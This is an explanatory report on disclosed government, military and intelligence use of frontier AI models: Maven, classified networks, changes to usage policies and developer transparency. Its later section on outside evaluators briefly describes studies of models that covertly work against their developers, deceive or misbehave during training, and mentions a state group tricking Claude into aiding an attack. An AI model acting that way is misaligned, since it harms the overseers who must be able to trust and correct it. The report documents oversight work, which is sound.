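# What is disclosed about government, military and intelligence use of frontier AI models

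## How frontier models reach government users

Governments, armed forces and intelligence agencies now use frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. The most relevant developers (the companies that train these models) are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, which makes Gemini; and xAI, which makes Grok and is now part of SpaceX. Their models are large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and computer code, take instructions in ordinary language and reply in writing. Officials use them to summarise reports and draft letters, and also for secret work, including analysing intelligence and planning strikes.

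Governments publish little about their secret use of frontier models. Outsiders learn about it from press releases, contracts, court filings, leaks to reporters and a few experiments. Any of these is easy to misread without some idea of how a model gets from the company that trained it to the official who uses it. Most of the evidence is American, and much of it concerns the Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which since September 2025 has also used the name Department of War.

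### From the developer to the keyboard

Frontier models usually reach Pentagon analysts through a chain of suppliers. The developer trains the model, and a cloud provider, such as Amazon or Microsoft, runs it on machines that the government has approved for its data. A contractor writes the software that feeds documents to the model and shows its answers to the analyst, who may never see the developer's name.

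The best-documented route is through Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, with Google as an early partner. Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and was replaced by Palantir, a company that specialises in combining data from many sources. The programme's main product is the Maven Smart System, a map-based program for intelligence and targeting. Much of what outsiders know about how it works comes from *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, which draws on public demonstrations, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson and unpublished Palantir documents.

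Maven collects drone video, satellite images, radar returns and written reports in one place. The version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, used 179 data sources in 2024. Maven draws a yellow box around possible targets using computer-vision models, which are trained only to recognise objects in images and are not frontier models. The user can select a target, compare the aircraft or missiles that could hit it by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack from the same screen.

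Maven users reach the language model through another Palantir product, the Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP). If an analyst asks which of the past month's vehicle sightings fit a pattern, for example, AIP sends the question and the relevant records to the model, which runs on the cloud provider's machines, and returns the answer to Maven. One AIP tool lets users question uploaded documents, and another lets them build assistants with access to their organisation's data. A former Maven technology chief told Manson that language models can also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. An unnamed official quoted in the same book said the models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. The figure has no stated method and comes from someone at an agency that helped run the programme, so it is best read as a sign of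 enthusiasm.

In November 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced a partnership through Business Wire and described how Claude would reach government users. Claude would run inside AIP in a Palantir environment, with an Amazon service managing the model. The Pentagon had accredited that environment for secret data, and Amazon's cloud supported it. A company announcement is good evidence for this sort of arrangement, because the parties would know, but poor evidence for the benefits the companies promise.

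Contractors can also change the model and leave the rest of the chain in place. CSIS described Claude as the model behind Maven's language tools. But in March 2026 a colonel told Rozouvan and Barton, in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*, that the Marine Corps was already planning to use Maven without Claude. By September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, was telling reporters that all the Maven work had moved to other models months before, and that its users now had ChatGPT and Grok (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael also said users liked the new models better, but the Pentagon was in litigation with Anthropic at the time, so that opinion deserves less weight than the list of models. Because the models have changed, a claim about what Maven did is hard to interpret without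 knowing the date and which model was in use.

Maven is one of several routes. When the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, or CDAO (2025), announced contracts with four developers in July 2025, it also listed an Army workspace that served the combatant commands and the Joint Staff, using software from a company called Ask Sage, and a department-wide data platform called Advana. Meta publishes the weights of Llama, the numbers that make up the trained model, so other companies can adapt it. Scale AI adapted Llama for military planning and threat assessment and offered the result only through its own government product, Donovan, according to Maginative's *Anthropic, Palantir, and AWS Partner to Bring Claude AI Models*. For unclassified work, the Pentagon has its own portal, GenAI.mil, which had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, according to Kelley's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M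 users, plans new model additions* (2026).

### Unclassified, secret and top secret

US rules classify information by the harm its release could do to national security: damage for confidential information, serious damage for secret, and exceptionally grave damage for top secret. Separate computer networks carry information at different levels. The Pentagon's everyday network, NIPRNet, carries unclassified material, much of which is still not public, such as personnel files. SIPRNet carries information up to secret, and JWICS carries top-secret intelligence. The classified networks have no open connection to the public internet, and only people with a security clearance may use them.

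Cloud providers need a separate authorisation for each of the Pentagon's Impact Levels. Level 5 covers sensitive unclassified information and unclassified national security systems, and Level 6 covers information up to secret. According to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*, a Level 6 cloud must be in a facility approved for classified work, on machines separate from those used by commercial customers, and may connect only to SIPRNet. Cleared US citizens operate Microsoft's version. Government customers may share machines with one another, with software keeping them separate.

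Sources differ on what Level 7 covers. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) describes it as a level for highly restricted data, whereas Martin's *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (2026) describes it as covering data only up to secret, which would place it no higher than Level 6. The first description better explains why there are two levels, but a report that a model is "on Level 7" does not by itself establish that the model handles top-secret material.

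A model on a classified network such as SIPRNet is a separate copy from the one the public uses. Public ChatGPT conversations pass through machines that OpenAI controls or rents. The developer's ordinary staff cannot reach a copy on SIPRNet, and its conversations are not routinely sent back to the company.

Isolation also narrows the choice of models. Palantir's commercial customers can choose from a catalogue of models, but Maven's users had in practice one supplier, because Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified networks. Michael has said that he could not just switch on a few others, since connecting each one to protected systems takes a lot of work. The agreements that the Pentagon announced on 1 May 2026 were meant to end that dependence. Early reports gave the number of companies as seven, but the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*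 lists eight: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Several of these are on the list at least as much for chips or cloud computing as for models.

### Civilian agencies, armed forces and intelligence agencies

Civilian agencies, which handle work such as benefits, tax and public health, mostly use unclassified systems. They often buy through the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, and must publish lists of the ways they use AI. The armed forces use both unclassified and classified systems, so a logistics clerk and a targeting officer may use products from the same developer on different networks. Intelligence agencies do much of their work on classified networks and disclose the least about it. Outsiders often learn about it from the companies that sell to them. In November 2024, for example, The Washington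 Times (2024) quoted Anthropic's head of sales on how Claude, delivered through Palantir, would help spy agencies process large amounts of data.

These groups of customers overlap. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, is an intelligence agency inside the Pentagon, and from 2022 it shared responsibility for Maven with the CDAO. The FBI is both a police force and an intelligence agency. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) sets policy for a "national security enterprise" that includes the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and any other agency that uses national security systems or "otherwise serve[s] a national security role". Its addressees include the Treasury and the Department of Energy. A department can therefore publish one use of a model and withhold another, and follow the rules in both cases. Some of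 those rules are not public, because President Trump also ordered a classified annex.

Some users work for governments other than the one that signed the contract. According to CSIS, NATO allies also use Maven, and a list of American uses would not necessarily include theirs.

### Why a sale reveals so little

Buyers decide what to use a frontier model for after they purchase it, one request at a time, whereas the purpose of an anti-tank missile or payroll software is roughly clear at purchase. The same copy of a model can draft a memo and help choose a military target on the same day.

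A contract for "AI capabilities in Maven" covers very different uses of language models. One is administrative, a searchable library of policy on sharing intelligence with allies. Another, as described to Manson, is finding patterns across thousands of detected objects, which bears directly on whom to strike.

Official announcements say little about how government users apply the models. When the Pentagon announced its May 2026 agreements, Federal News Network observed that it was not clear how the department would use the tools. The Pentagon did report that more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil in five months and written tens of millions of prompts. These totals don't distinguish between types of use, such as shortening an email and ranking targets, and a rare use would be too small a share to notice.

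The opposite mistake is to credit the model with everything the surrounding system does. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* says Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran. CSIS attributes a similar number to the Maven Smart System, which includes sensors, computer vision and human operators. Both accounts may be right, but neither establishes what the language model contributed to any individual strike.

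The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not close the gap. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which sets out the policy, requires designers to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most weapons that select and attack targets on their own, before development and again before fielding. The directive prohibits no particular weapon, as the official behind the 2023 revision told Breaking Defense. It also does not apply to systems that are not weapons, so it seems not to cover a model that sorts reports for a human targeting officer, however much the officer relies on the result.

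### Who might be told

The sale reveals little about how a model is used, so someone has to disclose that separately, and what they disclose depends on the audience. The public learns from press releases, published policies and the press. Legislators and inspectors general (the watchdogs inside US departments) can receive classified information in private, which is known as closed disclosure. Courts can compel evidence in a lawsuit, though judges may seal part of it. The developer is also an audience, because a company whose model runs on a network it cannot reach may know less about the model's use than the customer's own inspectors do.

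Information given to one audience may not reach others. On 6 July 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, that the Pentagon had given neither Congress nor the public meaningful details of how it planned to use the models. In *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, Warren (2026) asked for the full terms agreed with each of the eight companies, and whether the military used AI at any stage of target selection. The letter is strong evidence that Warren did not have the contracts, but weaker evidence about Congress as a whole, because a committee might have had a closed briefing that nobody is allowed to mention. She asked for unclassified answers as far as practicable, which would have informed both Congress and the public.

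Legislators have also tried to make reporting routine. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes an October 2026 proposal that would direct the defense secretary to set new reporting requirements for large AI contractors. Earlier Senate provisions on autonomous weapons and military AI faced an uncertain path through Congress, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

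The June memorandum would reduce developers' control over models the military depends on. In it, the president told agencies to ensure that no company can disable such a model, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This requirement does not determine how much developers are told about the use of their models, which could range from full reports to nothing.

### Chronology, 2024 to 2026

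- **January 2024:** OpenAI removes its blanket ban on military use.
- **June 2024:** Anthropic creates government exceptions to its usage policy.
- **November 2024:** Meta opens Llama to US defence work; Claude reaches secret networks.
- **February 2025:** Google drops its pledge on weapons and surveillance.
- **July 2025:** Pentagon contracts with four developers.
- **December 2025:** GenAI.mil opens.
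- **January 2026:** US raid captures Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro; Hegseth orders "any lawful use" terms.
- **February–March 2026:** xAI and OpenAI reach classified deals; war in Iran begins; Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk; Anthropic sues.
- **May 2026:** Eight-company agreements for classified networks.
- **June 2026:** NSPM-11.
- **July 2026:** Warren's letter.
- **August 2026:** ChatGPT and Grok join GenAI.mil, as Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported.
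- **September 2026:** Revision of Directive 3000.09 falls due; Pentagon puts its move off Claude at 90%.
- **October 2026:** Bipartisan Senate reporting bill.

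## How developers' usage policies changed to allow military and intelligence work

A usage policy is a developer's published rules on what customers may do with its models. OpenAI's policy banned military use until January 2024. Eighteen months later, the Pentagon had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI for prototypes whose uses included "warfighting", according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

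Some developers allowed military and intelligence work by deleting a ban from their usage policies. Others kept their bans but made exceptions for certain government customers, or reserved the right to agree to different rules in a contract. How much outsiders can still learn from a company's published policy depends on which approach it took.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's old policy prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm", and its examples included "weapons development" and "military and warfare". On 10 January 2024, the company published a rewritten policy that removed the words "military and warfare". The new policy still prohibited customers from using the service to harm themselves or others, and it still gave developing or using weapons as an example of harm. OpenAI did not announce the deletion. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and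 Warfare”* (2024) made it public two days later.

OpenAI gave two explanations for the change. Its spokesperson Niko Felix first said the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, such as "Don't harm others". He declined to say whether that principle ruled out all military use, but said that nobody, including the military, could use the tools to develop weapons, injure people or destroy property. In a later email, OpenAI said it wanted to pursue national security work that fitted its mission, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and that the new wording was meant to provide "the ability to have these discussions". The second explanation is much easier to believe, because "military and warfare" was already clear wording and Felix would not say how much military use its replacement ruled out.

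Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told The Intercept that changing the policy's wording from "military and warfare" to "weapons" could leave OpenAI free to support military operations, as long as nobody was developing a weapon in the narrow sense. That reading has held up well, because military work such as summarising intelligence reports or searching a month of vehicle sightings for a pattern doesn't involve developing a weapon.

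In October 2025 OpenAI adopted a single policy for all its products. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, the policy requires customers to get OpenAI's review and approval before using its services for national security or intelligence purposes. OpenAI's *Usage Policies* (2025) also prohibit automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including national security and law enforcement, "without human review". The company has therefore moved from banning this work, to saying almost nothing about it, to allowing it with approval. The policy does not list who has requested or received that approval.

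OpenAI published the latest revision on 21 October 2026. *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) explains that, from 20 November, services that give other people direct access to OpenAI's models need the company's approval, but apps that only build a model into their own features do not. Contractors that bring models to government users could fall into either category.

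The rules for military users of ChatGPT are no longer all in OpenAI's usage policy. During 2026 OpenAI published separate principles for national security and law enforcement partnerships, which cover its existing Pentagon work. These principles refer to restrictions in the Pentagon contract on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The government has released only part of that contract.

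### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from 6 June of that year, banned particular activities rather than setting a single rule for military use. It prohibited customers from using Claude to design, modify or distribute weapons, select content for a government to censor, or track people without their consent. The policy gave "battlefield management applications" as an example of banned tracking. Police forces could use Claude for office work and to look for missing people, but for little else.

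A paragraph near the top of the same document allowed Anthropic to sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that adjusted these restrictions to the customer's mission and legal powers, if Anthropic judged the contract's own restrictions and safeguards to be adequate.

In *Expanding access to Claude for government*, published that month, Anthropic said it had written "a set of contractual exceptions" to its usage policy for "carefully selected government agencies". These agencies could now use Claude for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence. Its examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and giving early warning of military activity so that diplomats had time to prevent it. The rules on disinformation, weapons, censorship and malicious hacking still applied to these agencies. The exceptions covered only models at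 the second level of Anthropic's scale of how dangerous a model could be.

Anthropic disclosed its policy change voluntarily, which OpenAI had not done with its own change five months earlier. However, Anthropic only described the exceptions and did not publish their text or name the agencies.

Anthropic's usage policy has had five versions, the first in September 2023, according to Rijo's *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (2026). Anthropic rewrote the law enforcement rules in 2025, and its *Usage Policy update* (2025) says the new wording was clearer but did not change what was allowed or prohibited. The newest version has been in force since 12 November 2026. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) also describes most of its changes as clarifications, which drew on misuse the company had seen in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance.

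The public rules on weapons in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* became stricter between the 2024 and 2026 versions. The 2024 rules covered making and distributing weapons. The current policy also bans developing or operating software for weapons systems, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement", and mounting weapons on drones. It still bans battlefield management. Anthropic added a sentence saying that the policy does not categorically exclude any industry, so an arms manufacturer could presumably use Claude for its payroll. Anthropic did not change the paragraph on governmental customers.

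Maven's language tools ran on Claude, although without that paragraph the policy would seem to rule out using Claude in a targeting system. The policy text is consistent with two explanations. Most likely, a contract exempted the Pentagon from the ban on battlefield management. It's also possible that Anthropic did not consider searching and summarising documents to be battlefield management, even inside a targeting system.

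Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 gives a rough idea of how far its terms for the military had moved from its terms for everyone else. The company refused to give up two limits, on mass domestic surveillance and on fully autonomous weapons. In its public statement, Anthropic called partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, "vital to the defense of democracy", although ordinary customers may not use Claude to build them.

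### Meta, Google and xAI

Meta took a similar course to Anthropic but gave less detail. Llama's acceptable use policy prohibited using the models for "military, warfare" and espionage. In November 2024 Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US agencies working on defence and national security, and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Scale AI. It cited competition with China and said it wanted American open models to become the world's standard. Meta exempted these users from the ban, which still appeared in the terms for Llama 4 in 2025. The ban is weak protection because anyone can download Llama's weights and run the model on machines that Meta cannot monitor.

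Google changed its AI principles rather than a usage policy. It first published the principles in 2018, after employee protests over Maven, and listed applications it would not pursue. These included weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", as well as surveillance that broke international norms. Google removed the list in February 2025. In a blog post announcing the new principles, it argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. The post did not mention the removal, but reporters drew attention to it. In the new principles, Google promises in general terms to maintain human oversight and respect international law and human rights.

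Google's pledge had limited what the company itself would design and sell, whereas OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage policies restrict customers. The deletion is therefore good evidence that Google had become willing to sell to armed forces, but little evidence of what a soldier with access to Gemini may ask it to do.

xAI never made a well-known promise to stay out of military work, so it had none to withdraw when it signed with the Pentagon in July 2025. Any special limits on the military's use of Grok would be in its contracts, and the company did not answer The Intercept's questions about those.

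### How each method changes what a reader can infer

An analyst at an intelligence agency might ask a model to read a month of intercepted foreign messages and flag any sign that an army is preparing to move.

Under OpenAI's 2023 policy, this would probably have counted as military use. A reader could infer that the analyst was breaking the rules, or that OpenAI was not enforcing them. After OpenAI removed the ban, a reader could infer only that the company no longer objected in principle. The new text did not show whether any analysts were doing this, or how many.

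Anthropic's exceptions of June 2024 are more informative, because the company described almost exactly this task. A reader could reasonably conclude that Anthropic allowed it and that at least one agency wanted it. But the reader could no longer apply the public rules to any particular agency. If a journalist found that a military command was using Claude to read foreign messages, outsiders could not tell whether this broke the rules, because they did not know whether the command was among the selected agencies.

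Readers can learn even less from the policy about what is permitted because a contract can override it, and not only for foreign intelligence. If the analyst then asked which of the army's headquarters should be bombed first, Anthropic's public policy would prohibit the request, but a contract could permit it without any change to the public page. The Pentagon's January 2026 order to seek "any lawful use" terms makes this more than a theoretical worry, since a contract on those terms would replace the developer's list of prohibitions with whatever the law forbids.

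A single qualifying word can have a similar effect. OpenAI's policy restricted the "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", and Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* pointed out that this may not cover legal monitoring. If the messages in the example belonged to people inside the United States, a court order might be enough to satisfy OpenAI's rule. Anthropic's ban on tracking people depends on whether they have consented, so a court order would not change whether it applies, although a contract might.

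### The charge of quiet abandonment

Critics say the companies gave up their principles and hoped nobody would notice. When OpenAI deleted its ban on military use, Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer then at the security firm Trail of Bits, told The Intercept that the old policy had plainly disallowed such work, while the new one emphasised "flexibility and compliance with the law". Because much warfare is lawful, Khlaaf considered the change a serious loss for safety, particularly with models that produce false information. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected that the change came while AI systems were helping to select targets in Gaza.

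The criticism broadened once the contracts became public. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military uses of AI at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that Anthropic and OpenAI were still talking about firm red lines on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance long after signing contracts to build "autonomous systems" for the military. She thinks this casts doubt on the limits. However, the contracts use the phrase loosely, and an autonomous system isn't necessarily a weapon.

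The companies reply that blanket bans hindered work that almost everyone would support. OpenAI cited defensive software, and Anthropic cited helping trafficking victims and giving early warnings of war. The argument has some merit. Read literally, OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare" uses could have stopped it from helping DARPA, which is part of the Pentagon, to secure computer systems. A ban that broad is also hard to take seriously in practice, and in 2023 OpenAI would not tell The Intercept whether it intended to enforce its own.

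But the reply justifies a smaller change than the companies made. If the problem was that its ban covered cyber defence, OpenAI could have added an exception, much as Anthropic did for foreign intelligence a few months later. The examples, such as finding trafficking victims, were also very different from some of the work that followed. By the summer of 2025 both companies had agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage".

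OpenAI dropped its ban quietly, and Google was partly open about dropping its own. Anthropic and Meta announced their changes, and kept their bans for everyone except the customers most likely to want the prohibited uses.

### What policy text can and cannot prove

Usage policies are good evidence of what a company was willing to commit to publicly on a given date. Old versions usually survive in archives, so anyone can check whether a sentence was added or removed, and the company cannot easily deny the change. The policies are also a fair guide to the rules for ordinary customers, who have no contract of their own.

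Usage policies are poor evidence of what anyone does with a model. In January 2024, The Intercept looked through the custom chatbots on OpenAI's site and found signs that US military personnel were already using ChatGPT to speed up their paperwork. OpenAI's ban on military use had ended only days before, so some of this use had probably started while the ban was in force. Anthropic announced that selected agencies could use Claude to look for sabotage campaigns, but the announcement does not establish that any of them did.

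A usage policy also cannot show that the company would find out about a violation. Anthropic's policy relies on the company's own staff to detect and monitor misuse. Rijo noticed that the latest version lets Anthropic act when it suspects a violation, whereas the previous version required it to have learned of one. This change makes enforcement easier where Anthropic can see what customers are doing, but makes little difference on classified networks, where it mostly cannot. When OpenAI defended its Pentagon agreement in early 2026, it complained that other developers had relied mainly on usage policies to prevent misuse in national security work. OpenAI was promoting its own deal, so its comparison with competitors deserves some scepticism, but the complaint is still significant because OpenAI has a usage policy of its own and did not think such a policy was enough.

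## What developers report about their government deployments

A usage policy shows what a developer permits. Readers depend on the developer's later publications to learn what customers do with a model. These include launch announcements, safety tests, usage studies and reports on misuse. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. Nearly all of this material covers use by the public or by the developers themselves. Government customers appear mostly in the launch announcements, which are partly advertising.

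### Launch announcements

In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a model trained or configured for government customers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were already using it, and only people working in classified environments had access. The company suggested strategic planning, operational support, intelligence analysis and threat assessment as possible uses. It also said the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information".

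The remark about refusals is the most informative part of the post. A public model may refuse to work with a document marked secret because it could have been leaked. This hinders analysts who routinely read such documents, and reducing these refusals would not necessarily make the model more willing to help with anything dangerous. But Anthropic did not say how much less Claude Gov refuses, or whether it also refuses less on other subjects.

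The post named no agency and gave no number of users. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) added that the models could work in top-secret environments, according to an unnamed person familiar with the product. This fits Anthropic's own wording, but it describes what the product can do, not who was using it or for what.

OpenAI (2025) launched OpenAI for Government later the same month to combine its public-sector work in one programme. OpenAI was more willing than Anthropic to name customers. AIwire's *OpenAI Announces $200M Defense Pilot Under New Government AI Initiative* (2025) lists the national laboratories, the Air Force Research Laboratory, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the Treasury. Customers could get OpenAI's most capable models in secure environments, hands-on support and advance notice of new products. OpenAI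 also offered custom models for national security "on a limited basis", but did not say who would receive them. The programme's first project was OpenAI's Pentagon contract. OpenAI said that government users would have to follow its usage policies, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security*, but the contract itself is better evidence of what they agreed to.

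xAI put its products on sale to the government in July 2025, on the day it announced its own Pentagon contract. It said that "every federal government department, agency, or office" could now get them, as Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025) reported. Google followed in August with Gemini for Government, which it sold through the General Services Administration for 47 cents per agency. Both announcements were about availability. At that price, an agency might well sign up before anyone there had a use in mind.

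Anthropic was more specific when it announced its Pentagon contract that July. It said that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, was making advanced AI available to more than 10,000 scientists, researchers and other staff, and that the lab's expanded access to Claude would support research on nuclear deterrence, energy and materials. Anthropic did not report how many of those staff used the tools, or how many of the users worked on deterrence.

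Launch announcements are good evidence that a product exists and roughly when the government could first use it, and sometimes of who the customer is. They are weak evidence of what the customer does with the product, because the company chooses the examples and has good reason to choose ones that will not embarrass anyone.

### Safety documents

When developers release a major new model, they usually publish a system card describing its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's cards for its public models can run to more than a hundred pages. They report how often the model helps with harmful requests and how often it wrongly refuses harmless ones.

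Anthropic said only that its Claude Gov models "underwent the same rigorous safety testing as all of our Claude models". It gave no results and did not refer to a system card. There is no sign of a separate system card for OpenAI's custom national security models either.

How well the card for the nearest public model describes a government model depends on how the two models differ. If the government version is the public model with different instructions and looser filters, the capability results should still apply, but the refusal results may not. If the developer retrained the model, for example on military documents, even the capability results are doubtful. Anthropic called Claude Gov "custom" and said it had built the models using feedback from government customers, which could describe either case.

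Anthropic could run its ordinary, unclassified tests on Claude Gov and publish the overall refusal rates, which would probably be of little use to an adversary. There are good reasons to keep some other information secret. A detailed list of what an intelligence agency's model will and won't do could help an adversary, and some of the test questions might themselves be classified.

Some developers also publish risk reports, in which they argue that their models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a chapter on misalignment, the possibility that a model acts against its developer's intentions. None of the chapter's eight main claims is specifically about government customers, but the chapter does distinguish internal usage, by Anthropic itself, from external usage, by everyone else. Anthropic claims that catastrophic harm is less likely from external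 usage than from internal usage, and "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

Government use presumably falls under external usage, together with use by students and software companies. This grouping is awkward because Anthropic can monitor its public service for misuse far better than it can monitor a classified network. The claim may hold for external users on average but be wrong for the few whose use the company cannot see.

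### Usage studies, threat reports and data requests

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish research on what people use their models for, but the data leave out most government work. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, covers only messages from ChatGPT's consumer plans, which excludes business and education accounts and ChatGPT Gov. The sample might include civil servants who used personal accounts for work, but nobody could identify them.

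Anthropic's equivalent is the Economic Index, which sorts conversations by the kind of job they resemble. In 2025 it used conversations from the Claude website and app, and later also traffic from businesses that connect to Claude directly through Anthropic. It doesn't cover analysts who reach Claude through Palantir and Amazon. The index can help estimate how much of Claude's ordinary use is programming, for example, but not how much classified use there is.

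Developers describe government use in detail only in their threat reports, which cover hostile governments. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool against about thirty organisations, and explained how the group had tricked the model into helping. A month earlier, OpenAI said it had banned accounts with apparent links to Chinese government bodies, some of whose users had asked for help designing systems to monitor social media. These reports cover misuse that developers have detected on their own services, so they would not include an authorised customer on an isolated network. As a result, developers' own publications disclose more about how Chinese intelligence has used Claude than about how American intelligence has.

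OpenAI and Anthropic publish government data request reports, which count how often governments ask them for information about their users, usually as part of a criminal investigation. These reports don't cover governments' own use of the models. If an agency buys a model and uses it to search messages it has intercepted itself, it doesn't need to ask the developer for anyone's data, so that use doesn't add to the count.

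### The transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, compares how much developers disclose. The researchers give each company one point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies. The indicators cover how the company built its main model, the model itself, and what happens after release, including how people use it and how the company enforces its usage policy.

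In the 2025 edition, the average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were in the middle. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and impact of their models after release. The average probably fell partly because the researchers made the test harder by adding indicators on subjects such as usage data, and because they assessed several companies for the first time. Still, the finding that companies disclose little about how their models are used is consistent with the other evidence here.

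The total scores are a poor guide to what companies disclose about government work. A company can earn points on enforcement by explaining how it handles its ordinary customers. Anthropic, for example, publishes how many accounts it bans and how many people appeal, but an agency using Claude on a classified network does not have an account of that kind. IBM's 95 also measures disclosure in general, so a reader can't learn from it what any agency does with IBM's models.

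### Outside evaluators

Evaluators can see material that a company will not publish, so in principle they could report on government deployments without revealing secrets. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it was giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. It was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. A month later, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

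OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access too. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers said the programme fell far short of that. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but agreed that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, one of the assessors, acknowledges that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

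The evaluators have stated, in varying detail, what they will study and what they may publish. Apollo Research's terms come partly from its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks involved in building Anthropic's models | Six staff with employee-like access | Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto a report |
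| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months | OpenAI can request the removal of confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward); a further test of its monitoring is planned | Saved versions of the model and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
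| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, with a handful of models | OpenAI can request redactions; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Researchers working inside OpenAI | Findings mainly for OpenAI's staff, with some published |

None of these descriptions mentions classified networks or government customers. OpenAI said its first assessments would concentrate on models "during training and internal use", which leaves out all customers. Apollo uses "internal deployment" to mean OpenAI's use of its own models, not a government's use on an internal network. Anthropic's description is broader and does not expressly rule out government work. But an evaluator with employee-like access can see roughly what an employee can, and Anthropic's ordinary staff cannot reach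 the copies of Claude on classified networks.

This limit would remain even if the companies widened the scope. Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. That aim is sensible where the company knows more than it publishes, but an evaluator at Anthropic's offices could not examine deployments on classified networks. That would take people with security clearances and the government's permission.

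METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had the same focus. It covered the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which let METR examine their most capable internal models.

Evaluators might still learn something about government work by accident, for instance from a conversation with an engineer. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo may use information from employee discussions only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Transluce's full findings will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee will see more than the public does.

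### How withheld evidence changed METR's judgement

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how much redaction can matter, although they concern the company's safety claims and not its government customers. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR read a version of the February 2026 report with five passages that Anthropic left out of the public version.

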